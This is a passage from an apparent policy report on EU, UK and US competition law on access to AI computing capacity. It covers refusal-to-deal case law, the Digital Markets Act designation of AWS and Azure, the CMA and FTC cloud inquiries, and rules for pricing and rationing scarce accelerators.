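In *Google Shopping*, Google displayed its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results, while its ranking software tended to push competing services down the page. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The rival services depended on visitors from Google Search and couldn't effectively replace them. But the Commission didn't have to prove that Google Search met the stricter *Bronner* test of indispensability, because the Court treated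 self-preferencing as a different kind of abuse from a refusal to supply.

The judgment doesn't make all self-preferencing illegal. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that companies commonly favour their own products, and that no general rule forbids this, even for dominant companies. Favouritism is more suspect if it conflicts with the purpose of the service or an expectation of neutrality. People expect a search engine to show them the most relevant results, and Google had put its own service first regardless of relevance.

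Cloud customers have less reason to expect neutrality. Google's chief executive has said publicly that DeepMind's frontier research gets computing resources first, so a customer can hardly claim that Google promised otherwise. A customer would have a better argument if a dominant cloud company said it filled requests in the order they arrived, then quietly put its own AI team first.

### Android Auto

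The Court went further in *Android Auto*, a case about an outright refusal. Android Auto is Google's system for showing smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused. Developers need templates to adapt their apps, and Google said it had created them only for media and messaging. Google's own Maps and Waze apps already worked with the system. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and Google appealed.

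Drivers could use JuicePass on their phones, so Enel could do business without Android Auto and would almost certainly have lost under *Bronner*. But in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a refusal may be an abuse even if the platform isn't indispensable, provided that the owner developed it for other companies to use and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23*, 2025). The Court reasoned that an owner that built a platform for outsiders doesn't need the same protection for its property and its incentive to invest.

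The authority still had to show that the refusal could hinder competition. JuicePass and its competitors had kept growing without Android Auto, but the Court said that this didn't rule out harm, since they might otherwise have grown faster. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* objects that authorities should give more weight to rivals' alternatives to a platform, because its owner's refusal may do little damage if those alternatives are good. The objection would matter a great deal for compute, where the start-up may be able to rent from a dozen other companies.

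### Public clouds and private laboratories

*Android Auto* suggests that EU law may treat two accelerators in the same building differently, depending on whether each was built to rent to others or for its owner's use. A hyperscaler builds its public cloud to rent out, so it probably could not rely on *Bronner* if it refused to serve the start-up. A laboratory probably could if outsiders had never used its cluster. This is an inference, since *Android Auto* was about software, but the Commission's guidelines support it. They apply the strict test to an input that a company developed "solely for its own use", and they define inputs to include infrastructure as well as data and services. Tyagi's *Cloud sovereignty and contestability* observes that competition authorities have looked only at public clouds because private ones exist for their owners' use.

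According to Chillin'Competition's *The next frontier* (2026), the Court now applies *Bronner* only if the company developed the asset solely for its own needs and a duty to share would "fundamentally alter the economic model" behind it. Adding another customer doesn't change the business model of a public cloud, but DeepMind would have to start a rental business if it had to rent out its research chips.

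The boundary is hard to draw when a company moves chips between its laboratory and its customers, as Google does. The start-up could argue that all of Google's accelerators form one platform, which Google opened when it began to sell cloud services. Google tried to draw a similar boundary when *Android Auto* returned to Italy's highest administrative court after the Court of Justice's ruling. It argued that Android was open but Android Auto was closed. The Italian judges rejected this, partly because Google had already let another outside app, Kakao, onto Android Auto.

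Letting in a single outsider may therefore matter, though experts disagree about how much. Mediaprint was already delivering one newspaper that it didn't publish, Wirtschaftsblatt, when it refused to deliver Der Standard. In Chillin'Competition's *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026) and the discussion beneath it, the law professor Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argues that Bronner's case would be decided differently today, because Mediaprint hadn't built its service solely for itself. Luc Peeperkorn, a former Commission official, replies that Wirtschaftsblatt had bought printing and distribution together, while Bronner wanted only home delivery. He would ask whether the company intended to run an open platform when it decided to invest.

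The difference matters for SpaceX, which trained Grok at Colossus 1 before renting the whole data centre to Anthropic. If Peeperkorn is right, SpaceX might keep the protection of *Bronner* against a third company by showing that it built Colossus 1 for itself. On Ibáñez Colomo's broader reading, the lease might count as opening the data centre and so end that protection. European law, like American law, would then give cautious owners a reason never to rent to anyone. Under the Commission's guidelines, it may also be an abuse to cut off an existing customer that competes with the supplier, if the customer's orders were normal.

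Public money can also affect which test applies. In December 2025 the Court considered fuel depots and pipelines that the Lukoil group had acquired when Bulgaria privatised them. According to the Court of Justice's *Monthly Case-Law Digest December 2025* (2026), the Court held that *Bronner* protects only owners with full control over who may use an asset. An asset bought at a competitive price counts as one the company developed itself. A laboratory wouldn't lose protection by buying its chips from Nvidia, but it might if it accepted a subsidy that required it to admit outside users.

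Some scholars think the looser rule shouldn't apply to physical infrastructure. *A Landmark Judgment* acknowledges that the Court's reasoning is worded broadly enough to cover other industries but warns that a wide reading could discourage investment. Stylianou (2026), in *Platform and infrastructure competition after Android Auto*, thinks the Court "may have moved too far too fast". Compute is a good example for their argument because a full data centre, unlike Android Auto, can't add a user without displacing another.

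### Reasons an owner can give for refusing

An owner can still refuse access if it has an objective justification supported by evidence. In *Android Auto* the Court accepted that an owner may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or if it would be technically impossible. The lack of a template for charging apps wasn't enough by itself. Unless one of those reasons applied, Google had to create a template within a reasonable time and could charge a fair fee that took account of the cost. A Google lawyer who worked on the case wrote in the *Chillin'Competition* discussion that the template took ten months to develop.

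The Italian judges found Google's safety arguments unconvincing. An internal document suggested that Google had kept JuicePass out as a matter of policy. A court could likewise reject an accelerator owner's claim that a shortage was its reason for refusing to rent them out, if the owner's emails showed that it had simply wanted to keep a competitor out.

A cloud company with no free chips would probably have a stronger justification for refusing a rival than a company that only lacked a template. A duty to write a template doesn't imply a duty to build a data centre, which costs far more and takes longer. Mediaprint also argued that it lacked capacity, but the Court didn't have to rule on this because Bronner lost for other reasons. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a supplier may protect itself against orders that are out of the ordinary. A request for 10,000 accelerators at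 once might qualify if the cloud company's customers usually rent a few dozen.

The excuse is weaker if the chips are available and the owner expects to earn more by using them itself. In America, that would be an ordinary business reason. Under the Commission's guidelines, a dominant company's commercial interests alone can't justify conduct that distorts competition. The company could instead argue that keeping the chips benefits consumers, for example by keeping its own service from slowing down, but it would have to prove that the benefit is at least as great as the harm to competition.

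A cloud company might also refuse to serve an AI developer because it considers the developer's models unsafe. The EU courts have been wary of such arguments, holding that a dominant company shouldn't take it upon itself to remove products it regards as dangerous. A legal ban on serving the developer would be a much stronger justification than the cloud company's own opinion of the developer's safety tests.

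### What the gas cases add

The closest European precedents for opening scarce capacity come from gas pipelines. In 2009 and 2010 the Commission closed four investigations into companies that controlled pipeline capacity and also sold gas. It made each company's promises legally binding without formally deciding whether the company had broken the law.

| Company | What the Commission suspected | What the company promised |
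|---|---|---|
| RWE, March 2009 | Keeping capacity on its German network for itself, and charging rivals too much to compete | To sell its high-pressure network in western Germany |
| GDF Suez, December 2009 | Booking most of the capacity for importing gas into France for many years | To release some at once, and hold less than half of long-term capacity by October 2014 |
| E.ON, May 2010 | Long bookings of most of the entry capacity on its German networks | To release about 15% by October 2010, and cut its bookings to 50% on one network and 64% on another by 2015 |
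| ENI, September 2010 | Hoarding capacity on pipelines into Italy, offering it in impractical forms, and investing too little in more | To sell its stakes in three international pipelines |

The case against ENI involved the most elaborate theory. Suppose a wider pipeline would earn its owner €20 million a year in transport fees, but the extra gas would lower prices and cost the owner €50 million a year on the gas it sells. An independent pipeline company would widen the pipeline, but one that also sells gas would prefer not to. Selling the pipeline would remove this incentive against expansion, while an order to release unused capacity would not.

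A hyperscaler with its own AI products could have a similar reason to build too little. But its competitors can put a data centre almost anywhere with enough electricity, while ENI's needed a route across the Alps. Hyperscalers are also spending so much that a complaint of underinvestment is unlikely at present.

Long-term bookings of computing capacity look more like the bookings in GDF Suez. Cloud companies have sold much of their future capacity years ahead, but many of the buyers are independent AI developers such as Anthropic, so cancelling the bookings would take chips from one rival to help another. A closer match would be a hyperscaler that booked most of the neoclouds' accelerators for years and left many of them unused. A hyperscaler that held the only large grid connections in a region without using them would be closer still, because a competitor can't easily create another connection.

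A regulator would also find it harder to recognise hoarding in a data centre than in a gas pipeline. Gas companies book pipeline capacity in standard units, so an official can compare what a company booked with what it used. Usage is a less reliable sign of hoarding for accelerators, since one may be busy with work of little value, or idle because it is in the wrong place.

The legal background differs too. The pipeline owners the Commission dealt with already had a duty under EU law to let other gas sellers use their networks, but no general EU law gives AI developers a similar right to use a data centre. Pipelines also last for decades, so GDF Suez could sensibly promise to keep its share of bookings below half for ten years. A ten-year promise about accelerators would make less sense because the chips would not last that long.

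## What regulators have done about cloud providers

Cloud companies have no general duty to serve their rivals, so regulators have had to look for other powers. Authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have all examined the largest clouds in the past few years. The European Union has gone furthest. In December 2026 it subjected Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to binding duties, though none of these requires either company to rent accelerators to a rival.

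### How two clouds became gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) binds companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. To designate a company, the Commission has to show that the company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, holds an entrenched and durable position, and provides a "core platform service" that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users. It doesn't have to prove dominance or abuse. The Act lists ten kinds of core platform service, including search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing.

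Most gatekeepers qualify by size. The Act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. *The DMA meets the cloud* (Zoboli, 2026) explains that cloud services had escaped designation because the Act in effect counts only a cloud's direct customers, who are mostly businesses. A travel website with 10 million European visitors a month might add only one user to the total for Amazon Web Services (AWS). If the website's visitors counted too, five such sites with no visitors in common would take AWS past the 45 million threshold.

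Article 3(8) allows the Commission to designate a company that falls below these thresholds, after a market investigation into factors such as its size, its customers' switching costs and its other businesses. The Commission opened two of these investigations on 18 November 2025, one into AWS and one into Microsoft's Azure, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets* (2025). It opened a third the same day into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, joined the investigating team, its first such collaboration with the Commission.

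On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it expected to designate them. It acknowledged that neither cloud met the thresholds, but pointed to their investments, their entrenched customers and the cost of leaving. AI also featured prominently in its reasoning. According to the Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and the two clouds seemed to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

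The Commission confirmed its view on 8 December 2026. It found that AWS and Azure are the largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and are important gateways for businesses that offer digital services to consumers. The size and breadth of the two clouds make customers depend on them, and proprietary technical features make them hard to leave. Large investments in AI reinforce all this, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

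In these findings, the Commission describes the companies' position and doesn't accuse them of any particular conduct. It didn't need to show that Amazon or Microsoft had refused accelerators to a rival, and it doesn't allege in its announcement that they had.

The investigations took just over a year, faster than most competition cases. Amazon and Microsoft now have six months, until June 2027, to make their clouds comply. They must then report their changes to the Commission and publish a summary. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*).

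*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. CISPE (2026), a trade group of European cloud providers, welcomed the preliminary findings but also objected to the omission of Google, calling it a "structural flaw" because Google is still far larger than Europe's own providers.

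The designations' omission of Google's cloud matters more for AI than for cloud computing in general, because Google comes third in cloud revenue but owned more accelerators than any other company at the end of 2025. Without a designation, even a much stronger list of duties wouldn't affect the priority Google gives DeepMind. The Act requires the Commission to check at least once a year whether more companies qualify, so it could still add Google.

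### Whether a cloud is a gateway to consumers

Amazon's court challenge may depend on what "gateway" means. Lawmakers wrote the Act with platforms in mind that bring two groups together, as an app store does with developers and phone owners. Zoboli instead describes the cloud as a vertical pipeline, in which the provider sells computing to a business that serves its own customers. A traveller, for example, doesn't use AWS to find a hotel. Zoboli argues that lock-in and economies of scale can make an existing gateway more powerful but can't turn a supplier into one.

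ICLE likewise accuses the Commission of confusing gatekeeping with size. ITIF, whose donors include Amazon and Microsoft, asks why SAP, Europe's largest software company, isn't a gateway to consumers if AWS is (ITIF, 2026). Businesses use SAP's main product to manage their accounts, orders and stock. SAP had revenues of about €17 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2025 and probably has well over 10,000 business users.

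Critics also object that the Commission departed from its own numerical thresholds. The thresholds tell companies in advance whether the Act will apply to them, and the Commission has almost always followed them, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, points out in *Brussels vs. Brussels*. The Commission had used Article 3(8) only once before, for the iPad's operating system, according to Truth on the Market's *The DMA’s Cloud-Cuckoo Land*. The iPad exceeded the threshold for business users, but ICLE says cloud computing meets neither user threshold.

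The Commission says that businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail need AWS or Azure to deploy and run the digital services they offer to consumers. On this view, a hotel website reaches its customers through the cloud even though they never notice it. Kirkwood illustrates how much depends on one provider with a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing.

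But a power cut would have disrupted them too, and few people would call an electricity company a gateway in the Act's sense. The outage is good evidence that businesses depend on Microsoft, but weaker evidence that Microsoft stands between them and their customers. The Act's definition of an end user is another difficulty for the Commission. It covers a person or company that *uses* the core platform service other than as a business user, so the simplest form of the Commission's argument works only if a traveller who visits a hotel website counts as a user of AWS.

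The best reply to critics who say that no ordinary cloud fits the definition is that the legislators themselves listed cloud computing as a core platform service. They presumably thought that some cloud services could be important gateways, and they gave the Commission a way to designate services that the thresholds miss.

One explanation is that hyperscalers also run online marketplaces, where independent software companies sell to the cloud's customers. Zoboli discusses these as a possible basis for designation, because a marketplace does bring two groups together. Manganelli (2026) also thinks the Act's logic fits clouds badly and, in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, likewise looks for a route to designation in the economics of two-sided platforms. A decision based only on marketplaces would be easier to defend in court, but it might cover little of the chip rental business. The Commission's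 announcement relies on the clouds' much wider role.

Amazon will have to comply with the duties during its legal challenge unless it persuades the EU courts to suspend them.

### What the duties would do for an AI developer

If the start-up that wants 10,000 accelerators asked AWS for them in the summer of 2027, once the duties apply, it would count as a business user because it uses the cloud to offer a service to others. A company that rents servers only to do its own accounting would be an end user. Some of the Act's duties protect only one of these groups.

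The duties that best fit cloud services concern leaving and combining services. Article 6(9) gives end users free and effective portability of their data, including continuous, real-time access. Article 6(10) gives business users similar access to the data that they and their customers generate. Article 6(13) bars gatekeepers from setting disproportionate conditions for ending a contract. A start-up that AWS had turned away could therefore move its data to another cloud more easily, provided that cloud had chips available.

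Free, continuous access might also help a developer that stays with AWS but uses spare chips elsewhere. In the earlier example, copying 500 terabytes to another cloud every month cost about $346,000 a year. It is uncertain whether the Act makes Amazon pay for those transfers, because a right to free access to data doesn't clearly include free delivery to a competitor. The Commission could settle this by using its power to specify what a gatekeeper must do to comply with Article 6.

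Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting end users' ability to switch between software and services they reach through its platform. Kirkwood thinks regulators could use it to unbundle the software a cloud company offers, and Manganelli bases a case for "cloud neutrality" on it. The rule could help a bank that keeps its data on Azure and wants to use an AI model from one of Microsoft's competitors. It helps the maker of that model find customers, but not computing capacity.

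The Act deals more directly with the complaint that Amazon copied software that ran on its cloud. Article 6(2) bans a gatekeeper from using non-public data that business users generate on its platform to compete with them. If AWS noticed the start-up's use of chips was tripling every month, Amazon couldn't use that information to design a rival product. The ban may be hard to enforce, since Amazon could say it had the same idea independently.

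The rules on tying are narrow. Article 5(8) stops a gatekeeper from making customers sign up for one of its listed platforms as a condition of using another, so Microsoft couldn't require Windows users to subscribe to Azure. It doesn't cover a cloud company that offers scarce accelerators only to customers who also buy its database or model-training tools, because those products are either part of the same cloud service or not on the list.

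A start-up seeking a right to chips would probably try Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, the most promising text. Part of it requires gatekeepers to give business users free interoperability with the same "hardware or software features" that the gatekeepers use to provide certain supporting services. Accelerators are hardware, but the Act defines interoperability as the ability of products to exchange information and work together. The article might therefore entitle a maker of training software to the same technical access to Amazon's Trainium chips as Amazon's own software has. If it also entitled companies to computing capacity, they would get that capacity free, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

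The ban on self-preferencing, Article 6(5), applies to "ranking and related indexing and crawling". The Act defines ranking as the prominence or relevance that certain services, such as search engines and online marketplaces, give to products or results. A waiting list for accelerators isn't a ranking in this sense, so Microsoft could continue to allocate capacity to its own applications first and give Azure's customers the remainder. The rule might affect how a cloud marketplace orders competing AI models, but only if the marketplace fell within a service that the Commission had listed.

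Article 6(12) comes closest to a duty to serve, because it requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access for business users. It covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so Microsoft has to apply it to LinkedIn but not to Azure.

Two other provisions would help a customer that is afraid of its supplier. Under Article 5(6), a gatekeeper can't stop users from reporting it to the authorities, and under Article 13(6), it can't worsen the service of users who exercise their rights under the Act. AWS would be breaking the second rule if it gave the start-up slower chips as punishment for moving some of its data to Oracle. The start-up couldn't rely on this protection if AWS had given it slow chips from the beginning.

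The Act doesn't compel Amazon to rent out the 10,000 accelerators. Of the duties described at the start, it imposes the least demanding, letting customers leave, and only small parts of the next, equal treatment. It doesn't open internal capacity either, because its main duties apply to the cloud services named in the Commission's decisions. Structural separation is possible in principle, but only as a punishment. If the Commission finds a gatekeeper in breach three times within eight years, it can open an investigation into systematic non-compliance, which may lead to an order to restructure the business.

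### The inquiry into the Act itself

The Commission opened the third inquiry because it partly shares the view that the Act fits clouds badly. The inquiry covers obstacles to using different clouds together, business users' access to data, the bundling of services and unbalanced contracts, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission planned to discuss similar subjects and the financial terms on which customers buy cloud services with experts on 1 July 2026, according to its *Roundtables* (2026). A final report is due by May 2027, weeks before Amazon and Microsoft must comply with the existing duties.

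The Commission has designated the gatekeepers before deciding whether it has the right rules for them, which one participant in a discussion that Zoboli reports compared to "building the house from the roof". ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, sees the inquiry more favourably, as proof that the legislators gave the Commission broad powers to adjust the Act. It also wants AI services brought under the Act.

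The most obvious gap is that no rule requires clouds to work with one another, although Article 7 requires gatekeepers to connect their messaging services with competitors' services. According to Zoboli, neither the Act nor the Data Act deals specifically with software licences that make a product more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud.

The third inquiry could also lead to a rule on access to compute. Under Article 12, the Commission can extend a duty from one kind of core platform service to another if an investigation of this kind has shown the need. It could therefore extend the fair-access rule in Article 6(12) from app stores to clouds without new legislation, although the European Parliament or the member states could block the change.

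One of Article 12's tests for an unfair practice resembles the advocates' complaint. The test is whether the practice keeps other companies from having the same access to a "key input" as the gatekeeper. Accelerators might well count as a key input for an AI developer. Microsoft's policy of serving its own applications first might then count as such a practice, if it left Azure's customers short of accelerators.

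An extended Article 6(12) would require Amazon to publish general conditions of access to AWS, including a way to settle disputes. Amazon couldn't give AI developers worse terms for competing with it. The start-up could challenge its place in the queue but might still not get its chips, as under Ramzanali's draft bill.

The inquiry's published subjects don't suggest that the Commission is planning this. They concern contracts, prices and technical compatibility, not the allocation of scarce capacity. A new duty beyond Article 12 would need a legislative proposal, which would probably take years to become law.

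### The Data Act's switching rules

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, sets rules for switching between cloud providers of every size. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months but has to explain why.

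Under the EU's Data Act, a cloud provider can charge customers only the direct cost of switching until January 2027, and can't charge for switching at all after that. The Act doesn't count penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges, so a start-up that leaves halfway through a three-year contract may still owe a large sum. The provider can also continue to pass on the cost of moving data between clouds when a customer uses two at once.

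The Act also requires providers of finished software and development platforms to offer open interfaces and follow common standards. In July 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for switching and interoperability. Zoboli says it is uncertain when they will finish.

Cloud companies had earlier drawn up voluntary codes of conduct on switching, known as SWIPO, but few of them used the codes, and the weak results helped persuade legislators to make the rules binding. Zoboli writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft responded to the law by introducing free switching programmes worldwide. Few customers have used these programmes, though, and the companies could withdraw them outside the EU.

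Some opponents of the gatekeeper decisions wanted to wait and see what the Data Act achieves. That argument is reasonable for switching fees, which both laws cover and which the Data Act has barely had time to affect. It is less persuasive for the ban on using customers' data against them, which has no close equivalent in the Data Act's switching rules. Neither law does much to help a developer when every cloud provider is at capacity. The Data Act requires a customer's current provider to help it leave, but doesn't require any other provider to accept it.

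### The British investigation

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated British cloud services for almost two years and concluded on 31 July 2025 that competition wasn't working well, because Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and few customers could easily switch. Customers in the United Kingdom had spent about £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and Google had a much smaller share. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a healthy market, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

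The CMA also found that Microsoft was harming competition through its software licences. Many businesses depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more for some of this software than it effectively charged customers who ran it on Azure, which made the rival clouds less attractive. The CMA classed this as partial input foreclosure, the mechanism that advocates of access fear in AI. But Microsoft could supply software to a rival without having less for itself, so the finding is weak evidence of how an owner of scarce chips would behave.

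According to Zoboli, the CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed how cloud companies compete, but was likely to matter more to customers and could affect competition more in future. The CMA's findings of market power covered cloud infrastructure as a whole, including rented accelerators, but the harms it identified didn't include withholding accelerators from AI developers.

The investigators recommended that the CMA use its new powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. They imposed no duties themselves. A company has this status if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can write rules specific to each company with this status.

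This power could have gone further than the EU's fixed list. British law allows the CMA to require a designated company to trade on fair and reasonable terms, and to stop it from using its position to favour its own products. In theory, the CMA could have written a rule about who gets new accelerators first. It would have had to show that the rule was proportionate, which might have been difficult after finding that AI hadn't yet changed competition much.

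In March 2026 the CMA decided not to open the two cloud investigations for now. Amazon and Microsoft had offered to change their egress fees and how well their clouds work with others, and the CMA chose to monitor the results. It also announced a strategic-market-status investigation of Microsoft's business software, to start in May, which would let it address the licensing problem directly.

The CMA relied on promises from the companies and a separate investigation to deal with two of the three problems it had found, and did not act on their market power in cloud infrastructure. That choice is easier to defend if AI coding agents make switching providers cheaper, as the CMA expects. But companies can reverse voluntary changes, and the CMA would have to open an investigation before it could make them compulsory.

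### The American study and the Microsoft inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has looked more closely than either European authority at the deals through which AI developers get their chips. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

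The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers. In return they received shares or rights to future shares, part of the developers' revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money renting computing capacity from the companies that invested it.

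The FTC staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could make it harder for other AI developers to get computing capacity and skilled engineers, make it harder for the AI partners to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors can't see. The case Ramzanali cites, in which a hyperscaler gave its large AI partner priority over a start-up, is relevant to the first harm. It is valuable evidence because the FTC could demand internal documents, but one case can't show how common the practice is.

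The report describes what the partnerships could do and doesn't find that they broke the law. It also predates SpaceX's lease to Anthropic and the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights over OpenAI.

The FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft late in 2024 that could have legal consequences, and continued it under the new administration. By February 2026, according to Bloomberg, the agency was sending Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information, with questions about Microsoft's software licences and how it bundles AI and security products with Windows and Office. The questions are similar to the British complaints and concern Microsoft's power over business software more than over accelerators.

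Even if the FTC decides that Microsoft has broken the law, it can't apply a ready-made list of duties as the European Commission can. It would have to prove a violation or negotiate a settlement. American law on refusals to deal would make it hard to base the case on a failure to supply chips, but a case about licences or bundling would avoid most of that difficulty.

| Authority | Claim examined | Finding | Duty imposed |
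|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, gatekeeper investigations | AWS and Azure are important gateways between businesses and consumers | Yes, in December 2026, though Amazon plans to challenge the decision | Digital Markets Act duties from June 2027, with no duty to supply capacity |
| European Commission, third inquiry | The Act's duties may not suit cloud | Report due by May 2027 | None so far |
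| CMA, cloud investigation | Competition in British cloud services works badly | Market power, barriers to switching and harmful Microsoft licences | None |
| CMA, decision of March 2026 | Amazon and Microsoft may need special rules for cloud | Investigations not opened for now | None, but both companies offered changes |
| FTC, study of partnerships | Cloud companies' deals with AI developers may harm competition | Possible harms, with no finding of illegality | None |
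| FTC, Microsoft inquiry | Microsoft may use licences and bundling against competitors | Still gathering evidence in February 2026 | None |

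## How compulsory access would be priced, rationed and supervised

No authority in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States has ordered a cloud company to supply accelerators to its rivals, so nobody has had to decide what the rivals would pay, which of them would go without when chips run short, who would check the service they get, or when the owner could still refuse them.

### What a rival would pay

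Suppose an hour on one accelerator costs its owner $1.50 and would earn the owner's AI laboratory $2.00 in profit. The hour is then worth $3.50 to the laboratory. Three outside companies each want the same 10,000 accelerators for a year. An established AI developer could pay up to $5.00 an hour per accelerator, the start-up from the earlier examples $3.00, and a company that makes chatbots for shops $2.50.

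Under the simplest rule, the owner charges its cost plus a reasonable return. With a return of 20%, the price is $1.80, and all three companies want the chips. The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a submission to a European consultation, favours a similar rule that would require cloud companies to publish their prices, show that the prices are proportionate to actual costs, and offer them to every customer.

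The main criticism of such a low price is that buyers want more chips than are available, and the price does not direct the chips to the buyers who value them most. If the chatbot company rents the accelerators first, they move from a use worth $3.50 an hour to one worth $2.50, a loss of about $88 million a year. A low price can also discourage companies from building new capacity, as in the earlier example of the data centre with a capped price.

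Regulators would also have trouble measuring the cost. If an accelerator and its share of the server and network cost $40,000, the purchase alone comes to $1.52 an hour over three years, or $0.76 over six. Investors and technology companies disagree about how long accelerators stay useful, so the owner would argue for a short lifetime and its rivals for a long one.

The other well-known rule adds the profit that the owner gives up. Economists call it the efficient component pricing rule, and Robert Willig and William Baumol developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. If an hour costs the owner $c$ to supply, and supplying it means losing a profit of $\pi$, the price is

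$$a = c + \pi.$$

In the example that comes to $3.50. A rival that values the hour at $v$ rents only if $v - c$ is at least $\pi$, that is, if it can make at least as much from the hour as the owner could. Only the established developer can, and the owner loses nothing by serving that developer, so the owner has less reason to delay.

Critics object that this rule protects all of the owner's existing profit, including profit that exists only because competition is weak. Perhaps $1.20 of the laboratory's $2.00 comes from customers who have few other AI services to choose from. A rival that pays $3.50 for the chips has to recover the money from those same customers, so they keep paying too much. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, held that the country's main telephone company could insist on such a price without breaking competition law, even though the price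 might include monopoly profit. Two years later the American telephone regulator rejected the rule. The rule also relies on a forecast of the owner's lost profit, which the owner has an incentive to overstate.

A price between the two would be what the owner charges a customer that doesn't compete with it. If a bank rents similar accelerators for $2.80, the rival pays $2.80 too. The owner still profits from the scarcity of chips but can't charge the rival extra for being a competitor. A non-discrimination duty would produce roughly this price, and a regulator could check it against real contracts if some were similar enough.

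| Pricing rule | Price per hour | 10,000 accelerators for a year | Who would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus 20% | $1.80 | $158 million | All three |
| What a bank pays | $2.80 | $245 million | Established developer and start-up |
| Cost plus the owner's lost profit | $3.50 | $307 million | Established developer only |

The start-up, which advocates of access most want to help, gets nothing at the highest price. At the two lower prices it has to compete for the chips in some other way.

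### Who gets the chips in a shortage

A duty to serve could spare existing customers by covering only new chips and chips whose rental contracts have ended. Somebody would still have to decide which applicants get those chips.

A queue is the easiest method to check because the owner only has to record when each request arrived. In the example, the chatbot company gets the accelerators if it asked first, even though it would get the least value from them. Queues also encourage companies to ask early and for too much. A developer that needs 10,000 accelerators and expects to receive half its order will order 20,000, which makes the shortage look worse than it is. Deposits would discourage padded orders, but a deposit of 10% of a year's rent at the lowest price is about $16 million, which would be a greater burden on the start-up than on an established developer.

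An auction gives the chips to the established developer and reveals what they are worth, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate it. But the owner's laboratory may bid too, and any money it pays stays within the company. If the winner pays what the runner-up offered, the laboratory could bid $4.90 for an hour worth only $3.50 to it, expecting the developer to win and pay the owner an extra $1.40. This is risky, because the laboratory might win and the owner would then lose a better-paying customer. A regulator could prevent such inflated bids by making the owner commit to a minimum price before it sees any bids, and then barring the laboratory from bidding.

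With a reserved share, the law sets aside part of the new capacity, say a tenth, for small or new developers. The start-up would then get its accelerators, but if it pays $1.80 an hour, it may prefer to rent them out. After paying for the chips, it would earn $105 million a year from its own product, or $149 million from renting them to the established developer at $3.50 an hour. Lawmakers could ban resale, but the chips would then stay with the start-up even if its product failed. They would also have to decide who counts as small, and whether a start-up backed by Amazon or Google qualifies.

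Use-it-or-lose-it rules make a company give up capacity it has booked but isn't using. They would not help the three applicants here, because the laboratory is using the chips. They suit cases where customers leave reservations unused, and European regulators have applied them to gas pipelines and airports. An airline normally keeps a take-off slot at a busy European airport only by using it at least 80% of the time. When passenger numbers collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to protect their slots, until the EU suspended the rule. An owner of accelerators could protect its capacity in the same way, far more cheaply, by running pointless calculations.

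| Method | Who gets the 10,000 accelerators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Chatbot company, if it asked first | Rewards early and inflated orders |
| Auction | Established developer | Small developers lose, and the owner may push up the price |
| Reserved share | Start-up | Officials choose who qualifies, and resale may pay better than use |
| Use it or lose it | Owner's laboratory keeps them | Owners can keep chips busy with worthless work |

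Lawmakers could combine these methods, for instance by reserving a tenth of new capacity for small developers and auctioning the rest. That would probably help the start-up more than a duty to serve alone, but a public authority would then have to pick some of the companies that get to build AI models.

The government might want priority access for itself. Ramzanali also proposes that the United States designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure. He writes that this would let officials use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to allocate cloud capacity for defence.

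### Checking for equal treatment

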